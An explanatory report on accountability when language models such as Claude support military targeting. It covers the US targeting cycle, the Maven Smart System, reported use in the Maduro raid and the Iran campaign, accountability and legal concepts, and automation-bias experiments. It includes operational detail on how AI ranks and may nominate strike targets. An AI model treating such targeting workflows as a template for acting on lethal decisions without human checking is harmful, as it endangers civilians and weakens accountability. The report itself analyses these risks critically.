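# Accountability when language models inform military strikes and raids

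## From intelligence to a strike, and what accountability means

Accountability for AI-assisted strikes and raids concerns who must answer, to whom and on what evidence, when a computer's analysis helps an armed force choose where to attack and the choice turns out to be wrong. Armed forces now use language models for such analysis. These are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, and they can answer questions, summarize, draft and operate other software. Military staffs use them to combine reports, images and intercepted messages into one overview, to suggest and rank targets, and to draft plans. People still formally decide whether to attack. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to a CNN story that KTVZ carried.

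Hegseth's sentence describes the last step of a long procedure. Many people work on a target before anybody attacks it. Each relies on what the others wrote down, and a mistake by any of them can lead to a wrong strike.

### One building through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence from a commander's aim through finding, checking and approving a target to the strike and the assessment after it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, set out the American version in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Its six phases may overlap or run out of order. Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise.

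In an invented case, an armed group is firing rockets at an airfield that American forces use. A brick warehouse stands on the edge of a nearby town.

The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in the operation, is responsible for the first phase. The commander wants the rocket fire stopped and issues guidance on which kinds of target to prioritize, what counts as identifying a target, and whether anyone else may validate targets or approve the target list.

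Most of the paperwork is done in the second phase, target development. Analysts study the rocket force as a system of launchers, crews, trucks and stores. One of them notices the warehouse, where satellite images show trucks arriving at night and an informant has reported crates. The analyst nominates the building as a target and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages in a central repository. The folder holds the intelligence, planning and legal information about the building. Regional commands also keep target databases and start filling them before fighting begins, so the warehouse may already have an entry that somebody else wrote.

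The folder has to contain evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *CJCSI 3370.01*, requires the analyst to properly cite the sources showing that a building is, say, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. The manual includes a sample checklist for this work. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted the manual's warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

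Target vetting, a check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, may come next. It is optional under the 2018 doctrine, and the commander asks the intelligence agencies for it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterization or may serve civilians as well as fighters. The Joint Chiefs reason that if the agencies had to vet every target, they would have too little time for the risky ones. A fruit company once rented the warehouse, so the commander asks for vetting, and an agency analyst replies that the satellite images are four months old.

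That reply puts the agency's doubts on record but does not bind the commander, who still makes the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that vetting responses clarify risk and uncertainty and are "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike".

A validation board at the headquarters then checks that the warehouse fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when it may use force. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law and the rules. Staff also check the no-strike list of places that the law or the rules protect, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, and the warehouse is not on it. The board adds the building to the joint target list, and a subordinate commander nominates it for attack. The joint force commander, or a delegate, then approves a ranked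 list of targets that includes it.

In the third phase, specialists match a weapon to the building, and trained staff estimate the danger to civilians nearby. In the fourth, the commander's decision becomes an assignment of forces. In the fifth, an aircrew plans the mission and drops the bomb. The sixth is combat assessment, which the Joint Chiefs define by effectiveness, meaning whether the attack achieved what the commander wanted. Such an assessment can overlook whether the warehouse was the right building to attack, because a bomb that lands where the crew aimed it has, in one sense, worked.

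Some targets get far less attention than this. If a drone crew sees men unloading rockets at the warehouse this afternoon, the staff use dynamic targeting, which usually fits the work into the current day. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists its steps, which soldiers call the kill chain, as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general diligence but accept that the folder may hold less detail when the crew fires.

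The 2018 text is no longer in force. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's account of internal documents. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes one phrase from the new version, as reported by Bloomberg, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and concludes that people will move from initiating strikes to supervising them. That may be right, but the phrase doesn't specify which actions, and they could include sending a drone to take another look at the warehouse. Until the Pentagon releases the new version, the 2018 steps are the best public guide to who does what.

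### Where a language model can enter

A language model can be used at almost any stage of the cycle. According to the CNN story on KTVZ, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions and their consequences but sets no other explicit limit on where in the kill chain a force may use AI. In the warehouse case, a model could condense the informant's reports for the analyst, write the folder's description of the building, prepare a first draft of the lawyer's advice, compare weapons, or write up the assessment afterwards. Its use in the folder matters most, because almost everybody later in the cycle reads the folder.

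Evidence of what forces actually do is thinner and varies by phase. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) judged that AI support for a commander's overall aims was probably still more aspiration than reality. They found reports that forces already used AI to nominate and rank targets. One of their language-model examples is a chatbot that a US company advertised for choosing the munition to destroy a given target, but an advertisement is weak evidence of use in the field.

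Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* relays an unnamed official's account that is closer to practice. In it, staff give a generative AI system a list of potential targets and ask it to prioritize them, considering factors such as where aircraft are. People then review the recommendations and take responsibility for acting on them. Much of the US military's targeting work now runs through the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI-enabled software platform and the company Palantir as its main software integrator.

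On the official's account, the warehouse would already have its folder before the model processed it. The model would then rank the building, perhaps third or thirtieth on the list. When a draft list contains more targets than the force can attack, the doctrine provides for a cut line, an estimate of how far down the list the available aircraft and weapons will reach. A target below the line will probably wait. The ranking can therefore determine which buildings a commander has to consider that day, even though the commander approves every strike.

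### Who makes the last choice

Software of this sort is a decision-support system. It gathers or analyses information or makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to use force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...", according to the definition reproduced in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons in whether a person or software makes the last choice before force is used. If a program puts a warehouse at the top of a target list and a colonel approves the attack, the program supported the colonel's decision. If the colonel instead launches a drone to circle a district and hit any vehicle matching a stored profile of a rocket truck, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The colonel chose the type of target and the area, but the software selects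 the specific truck and the drone attacks it. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines.

The two kinds of system also cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a delivery van for a rocket truck will hit the van unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard that output. For autonomous weapons, designers and commanders have tended to set limits in advance on target types, area and duration, or to keep a way to switch the weapon off.

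Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on how a force has configured it at the time. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system fires by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

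The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons, and a program that only produces target lists falls outside its definitions, as Wondrasek points out. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. One analyst called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reported.

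### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which people apply the word to nearly anything they like in a government, such as openness, fairness or even efficiency. That loose sense can't help anyone find out whether a particular officer is accountable for a strike on a particular warehouse.

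An actor can be a person or an organisation, so the commander, the intelligence agency and the company that supplied the model could all be actors. A forum can be a superior officer, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It need not be the actor's boss, since a court tries officers it did not appoint. The obligation may be formal, like a summons, or informal, like the pressure to hold a press conference.

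Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, such as a ruined reputation, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it can come from a body other than the forum that asked the questions. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave a parliament to act on it.

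If the air force publishes its video of the warehouse strike, that is transparency. It gives a forum evidence but does not by itself make anyone answer questions, so it falls short of the definition of accountability. Asking the town's elders beforehand which buildings to avoid is consultation, which also falls short because accountability in this sense concerns what the actor has already done. Requiring the commander to appear before a board of inquiry that can read the folder, ask why nobody replaced four-month-old images and recommend dismissal meets every element of the definition.

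The scheme is harder to apply to war than to Brussels. Target folders are usually secret, and the families in the town, who have the strongest reason to question the commander, normally have no right to read them or to question anyone. The forums that can see the evidence tend to be part of the force or government that carried out the strike.

Forums also apply different standards. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. When allies share a target list, the same strike could pass one country's inquiry and fail another's.

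### Cause, blame, guilt, liability and attribution

People use the word "responsible" for accountability and for several related ideas, and in a single case one of these can apply to someone when another does not. Suppose the bomb destroys the warehouse and kills seven carpenters. The armed group had moved its rockets out two months earlier, and a furniture maker had moved in. An informant had reported the change. The language model's summary omitted that report, the analyst did not open the originals, and the lawyer and the board relied on the folder. The commander had the agency's warning about old images and approved the strike anyway.

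Causal responsibility is a factual matter of whose acts or omissions made a difference to the outcome. The many causes here include the aircrew, the commander, the analyst and the model's faulty summary, since software can be a cause of a death just as a cracked bolt can.

Moral blame also requires, roughly, that a person could have known better and had no good excuse. The crew caused the deaths most directly but probably deserve no blame, since they had no way of learning about the carpenters. The analyst deserves some. If a superior had demanded forty folders a day, part of the analyst's blame would pass to that superior, even though the superior never handled this folder.

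To establish criminal guilt, a prosecutor must prove the crime as the law defines it, including the required state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. The commander's belief that the building held rockets is a defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, even if the commander was careless in forming it, so a person can deserve blame without being guilty of the crime.

Civil liability is a duty under domestic law to pay for harm. A statute can impose this duty without any fault, which is called strict liability, and the law can shield a government from suits over combat even when fault is obvious. The carpenters' families might therefore lose in court for a reason unrelated to what anyone in the headquarters did.

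In international law, attribution is the question of whether conduct counts as the state's own. The acts of a country's armed forces do, so the strike is the state's act even if no inquiry ever identifies who erred. The state is in the wrong, and owes reparation, only if the strike also broke one of its international obligations.

Accountability is independent of all five. Suppose the commander answers every question before a board with real powers, and the board finds an honest and reasonable mistake and closes the case. The commander has been held fully accountable and is not guilty. If the commander had known about the carpenters, there would be guilt, but there would be no accountability if nobody ever opened the file or asked questions.

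### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

A forum needs a standard to judge by. For attacks in war, the main standard is the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which consists of the treaties and customary rules on conduct in war. Three of its rules apply to the choice of targets.

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
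- Proportionality: attackers must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and must do what is feasible to verify their targets and to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm.

All three duties bind people and states, whatever software they use. Assaad and Dorsey, an engineer and a lawyer, argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that nobody can outsource these duties to technology and that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets. They add that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into such systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible. Commanders must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of a strike.

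In the warehouse case, the commander may have had little to weigh. Nobody meant to hit civilians, and a commander who trusted the folder would have expected few of them inside. The hardest questions would be practical ones about precautions, such as whether a drone was free that week to take a new picture of the building.

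## What language models do in strikes and raids

An American commander deciding about the warehouse today would probably view it on the Maven Smart System, which can show the satellite image, the informant's report, the positions of nearby aircraft and the order to attack in one interface. The platform combines several kinds of software, and a language model does only some of the work. News stories often credit whatever the platform does to "AI" in general, or to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models.

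### Inside the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 and first used it to sort through drone video (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, soon became the main industry partner. The Maven Smart System grew out of the project. In an official message, the Marine Corps describes the system as "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial software that holds the Defense Department's own data (reported in Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

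Maven mainly brings data together and displays it on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as cited by CSIS. Such sources can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals, documents, troop records and supply data. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time collecting the data and 3 percent analysing it.

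Computer vision software, which recognizes objects in images, first scans live drone or satellite feeds for possible targets and draws a yellow box around each on the user's screen. It can also count vehicles or people. Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. At the warehouse, such software could mark the trucks in the yard but could not tell whether the crates inside held rockets or chairs.

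Once a user has selected a target, a separate algorithm proposes and ranks the American aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user compares these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. This algorithm does not rank targets. Accounts of "AI ranking" in the Iran war do not always make clear whether targets or forces were being ranked.

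Language models reach the platform through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, a layer of software that connects another company's model to Maven's data. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe several tools built on it:

- Maven Threads lets users upload documents and carry out tasks or analyses with them. An analyst could upload thirty informant reports and ask which of them mention the warehouse.
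- Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants with access to an organization's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets staff build, test and release functions that run on a language model, without writing code. One such function might extract the place and date from every new report.

A language model also supports a library of rules on which intelligence the United States may share with foreign partners. The library is part of a portal that handles disclosure requests.

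Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action. If computer vision has marked trucks at the warehouse on thirty nights, a language model might connect those nights with the rocket attacks and write that the building supplies the launch crews. An analyst can check whether a truck was marked correctly by looking at the image, but checking the language model's claim means reviewing the dates, the attacks and other possible explanations for the traffic.

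Much of the public detail about these tools comes from Palantir, which sells them. In its 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several proposed plans and advanced one of them in the same window, but the scenario illustrated features that were still planned. A company blog post from March 2026, which is closer to current practice, described detections from a drone's sensors going to Maven and then to an AIP assistant, which recommended next steps.

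Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude had a more modest role in the system. Kahn compared it to a chatbot that sits "on top" of existing software and appears only in tightly controlled places. Claude had no connection to "effectors", so it could not issue commands to weapons.

Some of Maven's best-known gains probably owe little to language models. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Palantir and Anthropic announced only in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there. Most of the reduction in staff probably came from shared data, computer vision and a common map.

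### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter said the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in the preparations, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*. Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation.

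Nobody has disclosed what the model did. Axios could not confirm its role and noted only that the military had earlier used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence. A raid to seize one person requires different intelligence from a bombing campaign, such as where the person is sleeping, who is on guard and whether reinforcements have left their barracks. A language model could summarise reports on any of these, translate messages or draft updates for a distant headquarters. All of these uses would fit the two sources' account, but some would matter much more to an inquiry than others.

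The link to Maven is also uncertain. CSIS says that reporting placed Claude in an unspecified Palantir system. Axios found it unclear whether the use was connected to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid involved its software, but the company denied having discussed specific operations. Neither statement confirms what Claude did. The disagreement fed a larger dispute over the terms of military use.

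No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel were killed. The public evidence supports little beyond the two sources' statement that the military used Claude, which is not enough to determine whether a model's summary influenced any of those deaths.

### The war on Iran

The record is much fuller for Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that the United States began on 28 February 2026. The White House said on 8 April that American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly credited Maven with helping to strike them. Both statements are official, but Stanley's office took over Maven this year and has an interest in its reputation.

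The White House said all the targets were legitimate military ones. Klare notes that The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities. One was a girls' school in Minab, hit on the first day. It is unclear whether AI had any part in that strike.

CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the opening 24 hours but doesn't name a source. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds, though people could have had longer to consider each target because many worked at once. American commands also fill their target databases before a war starts, so staff had probably prepared many of the opening day's targets well in advance. After the first day, the average fell to roughly 320 a day.

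Estimates of how much Maven sped up strikes differ. CSIS calls the opening day of the Iran campaign a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If American forces could manage anything near half the Iran rate in 2003, without Maven, the tenfold figure can't be the increase in how many targets they could bomb. It may be the increase in how many targets a staff of a given size can process.

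In Manson's book, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold gain. Kane and Chaudhry cite the same book for a rate of 5,000 targets in a day, about fifteen times the average over the 38 days in Iran. If that capacity is real, aircraft, munitions or commanders' choices limited the pace of the campaign, rather than a shortage of targets. In that case, staff could have used some of the time the software saved to check targets more carefully, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

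Officials described the software's work in general terms while the fighting continued. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said on 11 March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped staff sift large amounts of data in seconds. Stanley said the next day that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the friendly unit best placed to hit a target and generated courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions. In Klare's account, neither official singled out a language model.

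The evidence that Claude was used in the campaign comes from journalists' sources. According to Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, CBS News reported its use within days of the first strikes, citing unnamed people. Capital Brief relayed that The Washington Post's sources said Claude was embedded in Maven and remained a key part of the campaign. Several outlets with separate sources agree that the military used Claude in the war, so it is reasonable to accept that it did.

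### Whether the model chose targets

Accounts differ on what Claude contributed to the target lists. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets" in the first 24 hours. In Capital Brief's summary of the Post's reporting, Maven provides the real-time targeting and prioritization, and Claude is embedded in Maven. The two accounts are similar, but they could lead an inquiry to different evidence, because a list produced by Maven might have come from computer vision, a database search, the language model or some combination of them.

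Klare gives the most detailed account. He writes that commanders using Claude and Maven together can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Klare names no source for these claims. Elsewhere in the article, he cites senior US officials for the claim that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. That claim is better supported, but it is about the whole Maven platform.

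Other accounts give the model a smaller role. In the procedure that Developments Today relayed, people or other software supply the targets, and the model only ranks them. Kahn's description of a chatbot on top of other software also suggests a smaller role. The description rules out Claude firing weapons but doesn't establish who or what first put a building on a list.

Part of the conflict may be about what "creating a target" means. Suppose an officer types a request for all rocket stores within forty kilometres of the airfield, most important first. The assistant searches the database, finds twelve entries, including the warehouse, and returns them in order with a sentence on each. The model has generated a list but has not created a target, because an analyst opened the warehouse's folder weeks earlier. If the model instead read the informant's reports and the truck detections, concluded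 that a building nobody had considered was a rocket store, and suggested nominating it, that would be creating a target in the ordinary sense, even if a person then approved it.

The public evidence for the first sort of use is decent. An unnamed official has described ranking, and such assistants are designed to search large collections of records. The evidence for the second is weaker, since it depends on reading "generate" literally in second-hand accounts. The second use is still quite possible, because Batir's description of finding patterns in thousands of detections comes close to it.

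In both versions the model could have influenced which places American forces hit, since a ranking alone can do that. If the model was asked for a ranked list, investigators would need the old folder and the ranking instructions, but if it nominated a new target, they would need records of how it reached its conclusion about the building.

### Which models Maven runs on now

Claude no longer powers Maven, according to the Pentagon and Palantir. On 27 February, the day before the bombing of Iran began, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to phase Claude out within about six months. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Corps' Project Dynamis, said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

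The rest of the changeover is harder to date. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the whole transition was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Pentagon officials then confirmed to the BBC that they had stopped using Anthropic's products.

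Both accounts could be true if the late use took place in classified systems other than Maven. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), by the BBC's Spanish-language service in Prensa Libre, says that the department had used Claude through Maven, but its summary gives no date for the switch in Maven. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. Belfiore (2026) notes in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor.

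OpenAI's and xAI's models are the most likely replacements. Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Anthropic's models, and that users found xAI's Grok far faster than both. This is an official's account of use on the platform, not a full list of the models that run there, which the Pentagon has not published. Since May, the Pentagon has had eight AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks, up from one.

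The set of models may also keep changing. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon must adopt leading models within 30 days of release under its January 2026 strategy. Two analysts who asked Maven the same question about the warehouse in March and in September could therefore have received answers from different companies' models. Public sources do not show which model was in use for a strike in the summer of 2026.

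Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the last two figures. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has told units at every level to give authorized personnel their own accounts. Most of these people probably don't work on targets. Stanley has said that Maven now also handles logistics, supply chains, readiness and budget data (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The user figures don't show how many people use a language model, or how often.

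Model-written text can also enter military work outside Maven. The Pentagon offers commercial models for unclassified tasks through a service called GenAI.mil. One official with access to it told Vincent that staff must run any product through AI at least once before presenting it, or "you don't get to come into my office."

### Other armed forces

NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS, but much less is public about which language models they use through it and what they use them for.

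Israel's case is different because its military built its own model. In March 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had trained a language model on intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages from the occupied Palestinian territories. The unit wanted a chatbot-like tool that could answer questions about people under surveillance. A former military intelligence technologist had described the project at a public conference in 2024, and unnamed sources supplied much of the other information. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. The reporters could not establish whether Israel had put it into use, and they did not link it to a particular strike.

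Lavender and the Gospel, the Israeli systems that feature most often in accounts of the war in Gaza, are decision-support systems, but they are not chatbots that read and write text. According to +972 Magazine's investigations, Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants, and the Gospel recommends buildings to attack.

Answers from a model trained on intercepts can be harder to check than summaries from a tool like Maven Threads. An analyst who uploads an informant's report can check the summary against the report. A model trained on millions of intercepted conversations may answer a question about a man's cousin without identifying any particular call. Unless the tool also retrieves the original recordings, the answer lacks provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and when, and the analyst has nothing to check it against.

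## Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Psychologists call these errors of commission and omission, respectively. An analyst may accept a language model's summary without opening the original reports, even when they are one click away.

If a model labels the warehouse an active rocket store and the analyst agrees, although a recent photograph in the folder shows stacks of chairs, the analyst commits an error of commission. If the model's summary leaves out a report that the rockets are gone, and the analyst never looks for such a report, the analyst commits an error of omission.

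### Telling bias from justified trust

Complacency is a habit of poor monitoring, whereas automation bias shows in a particular decision. An analyst who stops opening original reports in March is complacent from then on, even if every summary until June is accurate. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

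Anchoring is the pull of a first figure on later estimates, whether a person or a machine supplied it. An analyst who would have put the chance of rockets at 50 percent might read everything in the folder and still settle on 80, because the model's summary began with 90. Confirmation bias starts from a person's own belief and can occur with or without a computer. An analyst already convinced that the rockets are there will notice reports of crates and skim the ones about furniture.

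Trusting a machine is often sensible, and following a wrong recommendation does not prove automation bias. Suppose an analyst asks a model about a warehouse, knows that the model was right about 94 of the last 100 similar buildings, and finds that no available evidence contradicts its answer. Accepting the answer is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

An investigator can test a single decision for automation bias by setting aside the model's output and asking what the remaining evidence would have supported, counting only evidence the person had or could have obtained in the time available. If that evidence clearly contradicted the output, and the person had no good reason to trust the output more, relying on it was automation bias.

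Given records of many decisions, an investigator can compare how often a reviewer accepts right and wrong recommendations. A reviewer who accepts 95 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones is exercising judgment, while one who accepts 95 percent of both adds almost nothing to the machine's recommendations. But matching a wrong recommendation does not always show overreliance, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *From Text to Trust* (2025), for example, includes such cases when it measures overreliance as the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person's decision matched. Experiments that record an answer before and after the advice avoid this problem.

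### Simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students flew simple simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

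Students who used an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The students with the aid also followed about 65 percent of its six wrong instructions, although gauges on the same screen showed the correct readings. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

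Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. On average, they underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing 81 percent when the true figure was 94. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Experienced pilots made errors similar to those of participants who pressed buttons for course credit, a task far removed from an airstrike. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the engine alert system falsely reported a fire. Experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, and afterwards they wrote on a questionnaire that the alert alone would not have been enough.

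Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that professional pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer questioned after a bad strike could therefore sincerely describe checking evidence that never existed.

### Friend or enemy

Few experiments have tested automation bias in military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Kahn is the former Pentagon official who described Claude's role in Maven.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

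In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the algorithm gave the advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

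That may be true, but switching doesn't necessarily show bias, because advice is partly meant to correct mistakes. The participants also had many mistakes to correct. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than chance.

People switched most often for the human adviser when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but they switched more often for the algorithm than for the human when the researchers described it as still in testing. Some of what looks like automation bias is probably deference to any adviser who seems competent, and a staff officer's bad summary might have misled the warehouse analyst too.

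*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under on the same test. On the easier rounds, where participants could find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide, the cadets' estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer when the algorithm recommended it was about 8 percent, against 18 percent for the public.

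Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. The young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at recognizing aircraft, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, although the gap in bias remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they want similar tests of sergeants and mid-career officers. Earlier surveys of military samples had mostly asked about attitudes, and the pilots' questionnaires suggest that attitudes can differ greatly from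 behaviour.

### Advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants saw eight aerial photographs, each for about two-thirds of a second and each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, rate their confidence, hear a robot's opinion, answer again, and finally fire a missile or withdraw. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from drone strikes so that they would take the task seriously.

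The robot's opinions were random. It introduced itself as fallible and disagreed with each participant in half of the twelve rounds. In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identifications in 58 percent of the disagreements. In the second, 423 Americans recruited online did so in 67 percent. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent among the students and from 65 to 41 percent among the online participants. The robot's appearance hardly mattered, since a machine that gave its opinion in a plain text box changed people's minds 65 percent of the time.

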